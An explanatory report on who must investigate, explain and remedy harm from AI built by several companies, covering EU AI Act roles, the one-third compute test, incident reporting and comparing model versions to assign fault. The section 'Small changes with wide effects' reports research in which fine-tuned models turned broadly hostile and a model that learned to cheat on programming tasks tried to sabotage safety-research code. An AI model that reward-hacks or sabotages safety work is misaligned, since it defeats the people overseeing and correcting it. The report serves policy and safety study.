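# Who must investigate, explain and remedy harm caused by AI built and used by several companies

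## Who is in an AI supply chain, and what is owed to a person it harms?

Several organisations often contribute to one AI product. One company trains a foundation model, a large AI model that others can adapt to many purposes. A second company may fine-tune it (train it further on examples from one field) and may build an application on the result. A hospital, bank or employer then uses the application. Researchers call this an AI supply chain or value chain. When the product harms someone, it is often unclear which organisation must find out what went wrong, which must explain it to the injured person and which must put it right. Several areas of law, including the EU's AI Act, product liability and contract law, help determine the answer, but they do not always place these duties on the same organisation.

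*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) starts from the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computer systems in 1996, when the people involved mostly worked for one software company and its component suppliers. Since then, the paper argues, components have often come to stay on their supplier's servers, under the supplier's control, while other companies' products depend on them. One of its examples is exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. A student with a complaint about the face matching would go to the university, which would go to the software company, although Amazon runs the matching.

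### The five roles

| Role | What it does | What it controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a foundation model and supplies it to others | The original training data, the safety tests, new versions of the model | How it trained the model and which faults its tests found, but little of how the model performs in a particular workplace |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that someone else made | The added training data and the tests of the changed model | The effect of its own changes, and as much of the original training as the provider documents |
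| Integrator | Builds an application or product on a model, often one it did not train | The product's purpose, its standing instructions, its links to other software | The product's design, but often not the inside of the model |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own work | Where it uses the system, for which people and under what supervision | What happened to the person, but rarely how the system arrived at its output |
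| Affected person | Suffers harm from an AI system or faces a decision that an organisation made with it | Almost nothing in the chain | The outcome |

An affected person may never have used the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which collected 9,001 recorded AI incidents, cites earlier research showing that the harm often falls on third parties, groups or society at large. Under the AI Act, someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer, so the role belongs to organisations and professionals.

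The labels vary from one text to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes three roles in the AI Act: providers of general-purpose AI models (the Act's name for foundation models), providers of AI systems, and deployers. An integrator will normally be a system provider. A modifier has no label of its own, but it can legally become a provider if the change it makes is large enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model and "user" for the hospital or bank, so two texts that discuss deployers may mean different companies.

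One organisation can also hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links between about 9,700 organisations. OpenAI appears as a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Some links run through intermediaries. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. The map starts from 36 large model providers and leaves out private deals, so it has less detail further down the chain, near the people a product might injure.

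How much each company controls depends on how the model is supplied. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes three broad arrangements. A company that builds its system in-house has the most control and a clear responsibility for the risks. A company that sends queries to someone else's model through an API (a connection between two companies' software) leaves much of the control with the developer, and may lack the expertise to correct errors in the underlying model. Control shifts again when a developer sells a system for a customer to train on its own data. If the customer gets access to the model itself, the developer knows less about the resulting version and has less control over it. Brown notes that the customer is still likely to need information on how the developer trained and tested the original model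 to judge the new version's risks.

### What each company can see

An organisation's "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues, is the point in the supply chain beyond which it cannot see. A company knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or what they did. The horizon differs between companies, so the hospital and the model provider may each lack information that the other has.

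Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation that finally uses the system. A supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential. The supplier may not know of it either. Or the risk may come from the way two companies' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. The third case is the hardest for the law to deal with, because the risk would have stayed hidden even if every supplier had disclosed everything it knew. It is also a problem for the solution in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which makes each company liable for failures in the layer of the system it controls, because a fault that arises between two layers does not fall within any one company's layer.

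Several companies in a chain can each add system prompts, for example, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a user's message. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each company can see only its own. If the model then begins to treat one group of people worse than others, no company can tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another company's, or the combination. A new version of a foundation model can also introduce new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, and the deployer may be unable to return to the old version.

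A company can benefit from not seeing the rest of the supply chain. Every boundary between organisations is an opportunity to pass the blame, according to *No One to Blame* (2026). *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical dispute, in which the company at the bottom of the chain blames a change in the model and the model provider blames the way that company built the model into its product. Both may be sincere, since neither can see the part it blames. The injured person may go from one support desk to the next without finding anyone who can help.

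### Three duties after a harm

Redress is the general word for what an injured person should get. It includes three duties, each of which requires different things from whoever performs it.

Investigating means establishing what happened and why. This requires records of the event and access to the system, ideally as it was at the time. Brown reports research that ranks a saved, time-stamped copy of the system above every other accountability measure, because later inputs and adjustments can change how the system behaves. The deployer may have the record of the conversation while the model provider has the only copy of the model version used in it.

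The affected person may not know that there is something to investigate, and companies seldom announce it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in them. Those filings exist to inform investors, so the figure does not measure how often a company informed a safety regulator or the person it had harmed.

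Explaining means giving the affected person an account of the outcome that they can understand and, if necessary, challenge. The deployer is the obvious organisation to ask, since it is usually the only one the person has dealt with. But a hospital that can explain how its staff used a piece of software may not know why the software gave a particular answer. Hopkins and colleagues also ask whether an explanation of an output that several AI systems produced together should combine an account of each system, or whether an account of the last one is enough. They found few or no standards on this.

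Remedying a harm means putting it right by paying money, correcting a decision, repairing the system or stopping its use. Anyone with the money, or an insurer, can pay, but a repair has to come from someone with technical control. For some faults, that is the model provider. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that changing a model once is a more reliable way to stop it from reproducing sensitive training data than having every downstream company add its own safeguard.

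The duties to investigate, explain and remedy harm can easily fall to different parties. Suppose a bank turns down a loan because scoring software from another company misread the applicant's income. The software company has the records that would show the error. The bank owes the applicant a reason and can reverse its decision the same day, but it cannot fix the software.

Hopkins and colleagues divide the possible responses more finely, into four. Recourse, as they use the term, means that either the responsible party or the injured party halts the harm. Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the person to their earlier position. Reparation is compensation. Prevention stops the harm before it occurs.

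They try the scheme on an imaginary hospital. A speech-recognition company updates the program that transcribes doctors' notes. The update improves the program overall but makes it worse at transcribing certain medical terms spoken in some accents. The faulty notes enter patients' records, where a second company's software uses them to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates go wrong, and doctors respond too slowly to some patients in danger. The hospital can stop the harm by switching off the sepsis software, but it cannot repair the transcription. The speech-recognition company can, but it may not know that its update affected the sepsis software. The sepsis company could lose customers and face lawsuits over an error that began with a company it may never have heard of. If the hospital buys a rival sepsis product, the problem may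 continue, because the new product could depend on the same notes.

In their account, each of these responses happens only if it is technically and legally achievable for the party that must carry it out, and if the parties whose cooperation it needs agree to it or have no choice. Liability law mostly affects whether the parties cooperate. A court can make an unwilling company pay, but its judgment does not give a hospital the ability to retrain a model it has never had.

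### Who pays: five terms

Under fault-based liability, a defendant must pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. For example, a cyclist who runs into a pedestrian while reading a phone must pay for the injury, but a careful cyclist who skids on ice that nobody could have seen does not have to. In an AI supply chain, the injured person must show which company was careless, but usually cannot see the evidence. A proposal by the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila, published by Mozilla (2025), would keep fault as the starting point but ease or shift the burden of proof and widen access to evidence. It would apply a stricter rule in some cases.

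Strict liability is a duty to pay that does not depend on carelessness. If a new kettle has a defective switch and burns its owner, the manufacturer can be liable even if it took every sensible precaution. The owner must still prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

Joint and several liability lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, causing a €10,000 loss, the pedestrian may recover the full sum from either driver, but only once. If one driver has no money or insurance, the other bears the whole amount.

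Lawyers use "recourse" to mean the right of a party that has paid to recover a share from the others, which English law calls contribution. Hopkins and colleagues use the word to mean halting a harm. A driver who has paid the pedestrian €10,000 might recover €4,000 from the other driver, if a court finds the other 40% responsible. For AI, the percentages are hard to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and each company's share in causing a harm would be difficult to prove. Joint and several liability moves much of that difficulty from the injured person to the companies, which have to settle the shares among themselves afterwards.

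An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. For example, a caterer hiring a marquee might agree to cover any claim against the hire company by a guest who trips over the ropes. If the hire company has to pay a guest, it can then recover the money from the caterer. Companies in an AI supply chain can make the same kind of promise to each other. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that contracts divide losses between the provider and the deployer and allocate nothing to the person harmed.

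### The triage case

In a hypothetical case, a model provider trains a foundation model and supplies it to an integrator. The integrator fine-tunes the model and uses it to build a triage chatbot, which asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how urgently they need care. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the integrator is also the modifier. A hospital, the deployer, uses the chatbot for its patients.

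A patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the chatbot tells the patient to wait. The resulting loss is €900,000.

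## When does changing a model make the changer answerable for it?

The integrator in the triage case fine-tuned a model that another company had trained, and the hospital may later change the finished chatbot. The AI Act has different rules for these two changes because it regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained mathematical object, and a system is a model plus the interface and other software people need to use it. A company can therefore be answerable for a system without being answerable for the model inside it. "Answerable" here means that the company owes duties a regulator can enforce. Liability law determines whether it must also compensate an injured person.

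Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, document its design and, before selling it, complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer's duties are lighter. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), they include following the provider's instructions, supervising the system, keeping its automatic logs for at least six months and suspending its use if it poses a risk.

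An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex I covers products, such as medical devices, for which other EU laws already set safety rules. The triage chatbot could be high-risk either way, since Annex III names emergency patient triage and medical device law may cover the same software. The integrator built the chatbot and supplies it under its own name, so it is the system's provider from the start and would be even if it had not changed the model.

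### How someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 sets out three events that turn a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system.

A hospital that rebrands the triage chatbot with its own name or trademark takes on the provider's duties even if it changes no code, although it can agree with the integrator to divide those duties differently. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain this rule by the trust people place in a brand. They would extend it to foundation models, so that a firm offering its staff a model under its own name, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", would answer for the model, while a firm using a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. The Act contains no such rule for models.

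Anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk also becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the first provider did not foresee or plan for it in its conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Whether a change is substantial therefore depends partly on what the first provider wrote down before the sale. If the integrator's assessment allowed for hospitals adding their own clinic addresses and opening hours, a hospital can add them and remain a deployer. If the hospital retrains the chatbot on its own patient records and the accuracy of the advice shifts, the hospital may have become the provider.

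The last kind of change is a new purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. In Hacker and Holweg's view, an employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few job candidates, even if staff check every result by hand. On the same reading, a hospital whose emergency staff began to sort patients with a general-purpose chatbot would become a provider and be responsible for a conformity assessment of a product whose inner workings it had never seen.

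### What the earlier companies still owe

After any of these events, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made this duty more specific. The first provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and "failure modes" (the ways the system tends to go wrong), and give targeted access for testing, where the new provider needs these to comply with the Act.

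The first provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects a company from uses it never agreed to. But the hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to sort patients would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needed to perform them. As worded, the exception does not help the integrator in the triage case, because the integrator's chatbot was already high-risk.

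A separate paragraph covers suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The agreement must enable the provider to comply fully with the Act, so it should also cover what the provider needs to investigate a serious incident. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of components. It also made breaches of the duty to cooperate and the duty to have a written agreement punishable by fines. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

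These duties can extend to companies that avoid high-risk uses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that such companies may have to help companies further down the chain comply.

Foundation models also have their own disclosure rule. Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must give companies that intend to build systems on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, integration instructions, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must supply it without being asked. A fuller file, which includes the testing process and evaluation results, goes only to regulators who request it.

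In the triage case, the integrator would learn what the model is for and roughly what its makers trained it on. It might not learn how often the model misjudged chest pain in tests, unless the model provider treated that as a limitation it had to disclose. If nobody tested the model on chest pain, neither file would cover it. The provider has no duty to inform the hospital, because the duty covers only companies that build systems.

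Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Article 53(1)(b), unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The written-agreement rule also has an open-source exception, but it does not cover general-purpose models. A company that publishes such a model for anyone to download may therefore need a written agreement with integrators it has never heard of, and it is hard to see how it could sign one with each of them.

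### The one-third test

Article 25 covers changes to systems, but the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Its preamble only allows for this possibility and states that the modifier's duties should then be limited to the modification.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, as an indicator of such a change. The company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

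A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose the model in the triage case has 70 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
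- The integrator's fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of medical conversations: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The integrator is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the test depends only on the amount of training text. The integrator would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become its provider.

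Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because the provider has kept the figure confidential. If a modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The lower threshold applies to the model in the example, because its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission has not designated it as a systemic risk. For that model, the threshold is about 79 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the main rule. A provider's secrecy can therefore make its customers answerable for much smaller modifications, although the integrator would still be about 800 times below the threshold.

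It also matters who makes the change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. The original provider can keep training its model indefinitely, and it legally remains the same model with the same provider. Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, because the model's weights (its parameters) may never leave the original provider's servers. The Commission considers that control over the weights may be important in deciding which company made the modification.

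A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the new version's systemic risks and notify the Commission.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Teichmann still treated the threshold as unsettled in June 2026. He suggests looking at how far a model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has put it to a high-risk use.

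### Small changes with wide effects

The compute used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of the work involved, but it can be a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. Experiments have shown this with "emergent misalignment", in which a model learns one narrow bad habit in fine-tuning and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the security holes. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. If each example were 500 tokens long, the training set would total 3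 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model above.

A comparison in the same study is a bigger problem for any test based on compute. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but rewrote the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The two modifications took about the same amount of compute, but a hospital would have reason to fear only the model trained with the original requests.

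Later work brought the effect closer to the triage case. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and afterwards tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Repair may be easy, however, since OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely restore a misaligned model.

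In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, and the 20% figure comes from questions they selected. An integrator using carefully checked medical records should expect a weaker effect. But the results show that even a small modification can be unsafe, so an integrator cannot rely on the size of its dataset to tell whether it has a problem. It has to test the modified model, including on subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

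### Adding consequences to compute

Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on compute alone to decide whether a model has been substantially modified. They were responding to the Commission's consultation draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third threshold. They also reject treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until its maker has tested it thoroughly, because many small companies could not manage the testing.

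Their own proposal keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works through what could go wrong as a result of the change. The scan uses methods from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. A modifier that finds major new risks becomes a provider, however little compute it used. A modifier that crosses the compute threshold also becomes a provider, unless it has extensive evidence that the risks have not changed.

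| Change | Commission's one-third test | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not met, as there is no training | Normally no new provider, unless the prompt calls for something like deception or hate speech |
| Retrieval (the system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question) | Not met, as there is normally no training | Normally no new provider, unless the documents create a catastrophic risk |
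| Light fine-tuning | Almost never met | Depends on the data: well-curated industrial data is normally harmless, while biased data can make the modifier a provider |
| Reinforcement learning | Met only if the training is very large | Generally a new provider, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
| Distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) | Uncertain, and a small imitation may need far less than a third of the compute | Generally a new model, whose maker owes a provider's full duties |

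Reinforcement learning is the technique most likely to reach the compute threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after the initial run may have used 40% of the total compute behind OpenAI's o1 model. That would be two thirds of the compute used in the initial run, or twice the threshold. The rule did not apply to OpenAI because it was training its own model, but another company that did this much further training on the model would have become a provider.

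When a company distills a model, its duties as a model provider depend on what the resulting model can do as well as on the method. The model rules cover only models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An integrator that distilled a large model into a small one that can only sort symptoms might therefore have no duties as a model provider under either test, but it would still be the provider of the high-risk system.

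Consequence scanning fits the experimental evidence better than a compute threshold does, but it is harder to apply consistently, as two of Hacker and Holweg's examples show. In the first, a company's retrieval system gives factory workers outdated maintenance instructions. The mistake could kill someone, but Hacker and Holweg would not treat the company as a new model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents. They think tort law and the rules for systems suit this case better. In the second, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports and the model falsely accuses a person of a crime. They count this as a substantial modification. It is defensible to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the system around it, but a company would struggle to predict these results from the words "major risk". The company also carries out the scan itself, and has an interest in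 finding nothing.

For the triage chatbot, the two tests probably give different results. The integrator's fine-tuning falls far below the Commission's threshold, but a competent scan of a model that advises patients on urgency would immediately identify the risk of a missed heart attack. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the integrator would have to document the modified model as well as the chatbot. Its duties for the chatbot would be the same under either test. Product liability law determines separately whether it also counts as a manufacturer.

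### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
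| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Article 53(1)(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers, including fines; complaints under Articles 85 and 89 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for products under Annex I |

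In December 2026, the model provider in the triage case already has enforceable duties, but the integrator's high-risk duties do not start for at least another year. Read literally, the rules apply from the earlier date to a chatbot that is high-risk by both routes.

Many high-risk systems will remain exempt after their compliance date, because a system already on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same version. A triage chatbot first sold in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years if the integrator made no significant design changes, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives the integrator a reason to avoid such changes, even ones that would make the chatbot safer.

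The amendment could also narrow Article 25 for medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws that protect people at least as well as the AI Act may replace certain duties under the Act, and Article 25 is among the provisions it can limit. Enforcement against model providers may be gentle at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026.

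### A right to complain

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The patient in the triage case could do so without being the integrator's customer. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act gives the patient no right to a particular outcome. Article 89 lets companies that build on someone else's model complain directly to the AI Office that the model provider has broken the rules, so the integrator could report missing documentation there.

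The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole authority over certain systems, mainly those where one company or group made both the model and the system. The Office can act on an Article 85 complaint about such a system and order the company to explain the system and preserve documents. These powers would not help the triage patient, because two separate companies made the model and the chatbot. Medical devices are outside this part of the AI Office's remit in any case.

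Neither kind of complaint leads to damages. An authority can fine a company or order it to correct or withdraw a system, but it cannot award the patient any of the €900,000. Fines that the AI Office imposes under its new powers go into the EU's general budget.

Hacker and Holweg see an indirect route to compensation through national law. In Germany, for example, a person can claim damages from someone who has broken a law meant to protect individuals, and they argue that the AI Act is such a law. If courts agree, the patient could base a claim on the integrator's breach of its duties, but only duties that already applied on the day of the harm.

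## Who must find out what went wrong, and can they?

In the triage case, the patient lost €900,000 after the chatbot advised waiting. The AI Act requires the provider of the high-risk system, here the integrator, to find out why it gave that advice. But the integrator has only part of the evidence, and some of the rest may disappear within months.

### The duty to report and investigate

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Harm that the system caused indirectly can also count, such as when a patient follows its bad advice.

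| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including serious injury | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but they are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects one. It can send an incomplete report first, so the integrator does not have to know the cause before it contacts the authority.

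The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule protects the evidence from the integrator's repairs, but it does not stop the model provider from replacing or withdrawing the underlying model in the meantime.

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to inform the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty. It must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, and Article 19 puts a matching duty on the provider. Six months is a short time for an injured person who must first recover, find a lawyer and learn that software was involved.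 Article 73 does not entitle the patient to a copy of the report, although a court hearing a product liability claim may order a company to disclose evidence.

If the chatbot is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the missed heart attack falls under the separate incident rules for devices. The model provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office only if its model poses systemic risk, which the model in the triage case does not. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

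Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment of July 2026 left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with Article 26, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, on the most natural reading, no system counts as high-risk, so no provider can owe a report. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers incident reporting. A hospital could still be using a 2026 version of the triage chatbot in 2029, and its maker might owe no report under the Act if the chatbot injured someone.

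Guidance has been slow too. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did not appear until 26 September. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission still listed this guidance as under preparation when it proposed the amendment.

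### Who has the evidence

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The hospital, or the integrator if it hosts the chatbot | What the patient typed and what the chatbot answered |
| System prompt and settings | The integrator, and the hospital if it added instructions | Whether the instructions discouraged urgent referrals |
| Retrieved documents | The integrator or the hospital | Whether the chatbot relied on outdated medical guidance |
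| Exact model version | The integrator and the model provider | Which model an investigator should test |
| Original weights | The model provider, or anyone if it published them | Whether the original model makes the same mistake |
| Fine-tuned weights and the data behind them | The integrator, though the weights may sit on the model provider's servers | Whether the fine-tuning introduced the mistake |
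| Training and test records | The model provider | Whether it knew of the weakness |
| Medical records | The hospital | Whether earlier treatment would have prevented the loss |

The retrieved documents are easy to lose. A hospital may update its clinical guidance every few weeks, and a log of only the questions and answers will not show which version the chatbot used. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For a triage chatbot, the integrator largely decides whether the log includes the retrieved passages.

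Investigators can learn a lot about an AI system without examining the model's internals. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites an analysis of 151 independent audits, which found that about 8–10% of the algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. Auditors can measure such a rate by feeding a system inputs and recording the outputs. Working out which company's decision caused the failures is harder, and the same article lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model among the gaps in existing law.

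### Replaying the conversation

Hacker and Holweg propose to find the source of a fault by comparison. An investigator tests the original model, repeats the same tests on the modified one and analyses the differences. In the triage case, this would work as follows:

1. Collect the fine-tuned model, the original version it was made from, and the system prompt, retrieved documents and settings from the day of the incident.
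2. Give the original model the recorded conversation up to the point where the chatbot told the patient to wait. Generate the next answer many times and count how often it is the wrong advice.
3. Do exactly the same with the fine-tuned model.
4. Compare the two failure rates. Since everything else was the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the fine-tuning.

Suppose the investigator runs each model 1,000 times. The table gives three invented results, each with a 95% confidence interval in brackets that shows how far chance alone could have shifted the measured difference.

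| Wrong advice from the original model | Wrong advice from the fine-tuned model | Difference in percentage points | Who is liable under Hacker and Holweg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 18 (16 to 20) | The integrator |
| 80 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 10 (7 to 13) | Both, jointly and severally |
| 170 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 1 (−2 to 4) | The model provider |

The number of runs matters a great deal. If the investigator had run each model only 20 times and counted no failures for one and four for the other, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally unreliable. Twenty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

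Hacker and Holweg would also use the results to decide what the companies owe each other. In one of their examples, a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance discriminates against some of them. If the original model shows the same bias, its provider, the modifier and the deployer would all be liable to those applicants. The modifier and the deployer could then recover from the original provider everything they had paid.

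The rule's weak point is its threshold. The original provider is liable if its model produces the harmful output in a "statistically significant number of cases", but significance depends on the number of runs as well as on the model. Twenty failures in 1,000 runs would prove that the original model sometimes gives the wrong advice. To judge whether a 2% failure rate is unacceptable, a court also needs a comparison, such as how often triage nurses or competing products miss the same symptoms.

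The last row of the table is also less clear than it looks. The model provider sold a general-purpose model, and the integrator decided to use it for triage. Hacker and Holweg themselves accept that an original provider is generally not liable for risks that arise only from a particular use, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations. An integrator that put a model with a 17% failure rate in front of heart patients could have run the same test before the sale, so it could hardly blame the model provider for everything.

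### Where the comparison fails

A replay can show roughly how often a model makes a mistake, but it may never reproduce the answer the patient received. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and turning the randomness setting down to zero does not always make their answers repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of the way servers process several users' requests together. After the researchers rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A company can therefore make its model's answers reproducible, although the model will run more slowly.

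The original model may also be gone. A provider that supplies its model through an API can withdraw a version, and the integrator has no copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. That is a useful precedent, but stored weights do little to help an injured person unless the company agrees to run them or a court orders it to.

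Some faults arise only from a combination. Suppose the hospital had added an instruction to avoid unnecessary emergency referrals. An investigator tests both models with and without it, 1,000 times each:

| | Without the hospital's instruction | With the hospital's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 failures | 5 failures |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 failures | 180 failures |

If the investigator compared only the two models with the instruction in place, the integrator would appear to be the cause. If the investigator compared only the fine-tuned model with and without the instruction, the hospital would appear to be the cause. Both are causes, but the investigator needs all four results to see that. Five components with two versions each make 32 combinations, or 32,000 runs at the same sample size of 1,000 runs each. Computers can handle that easily, but getting every company to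 hand over its component is harder.

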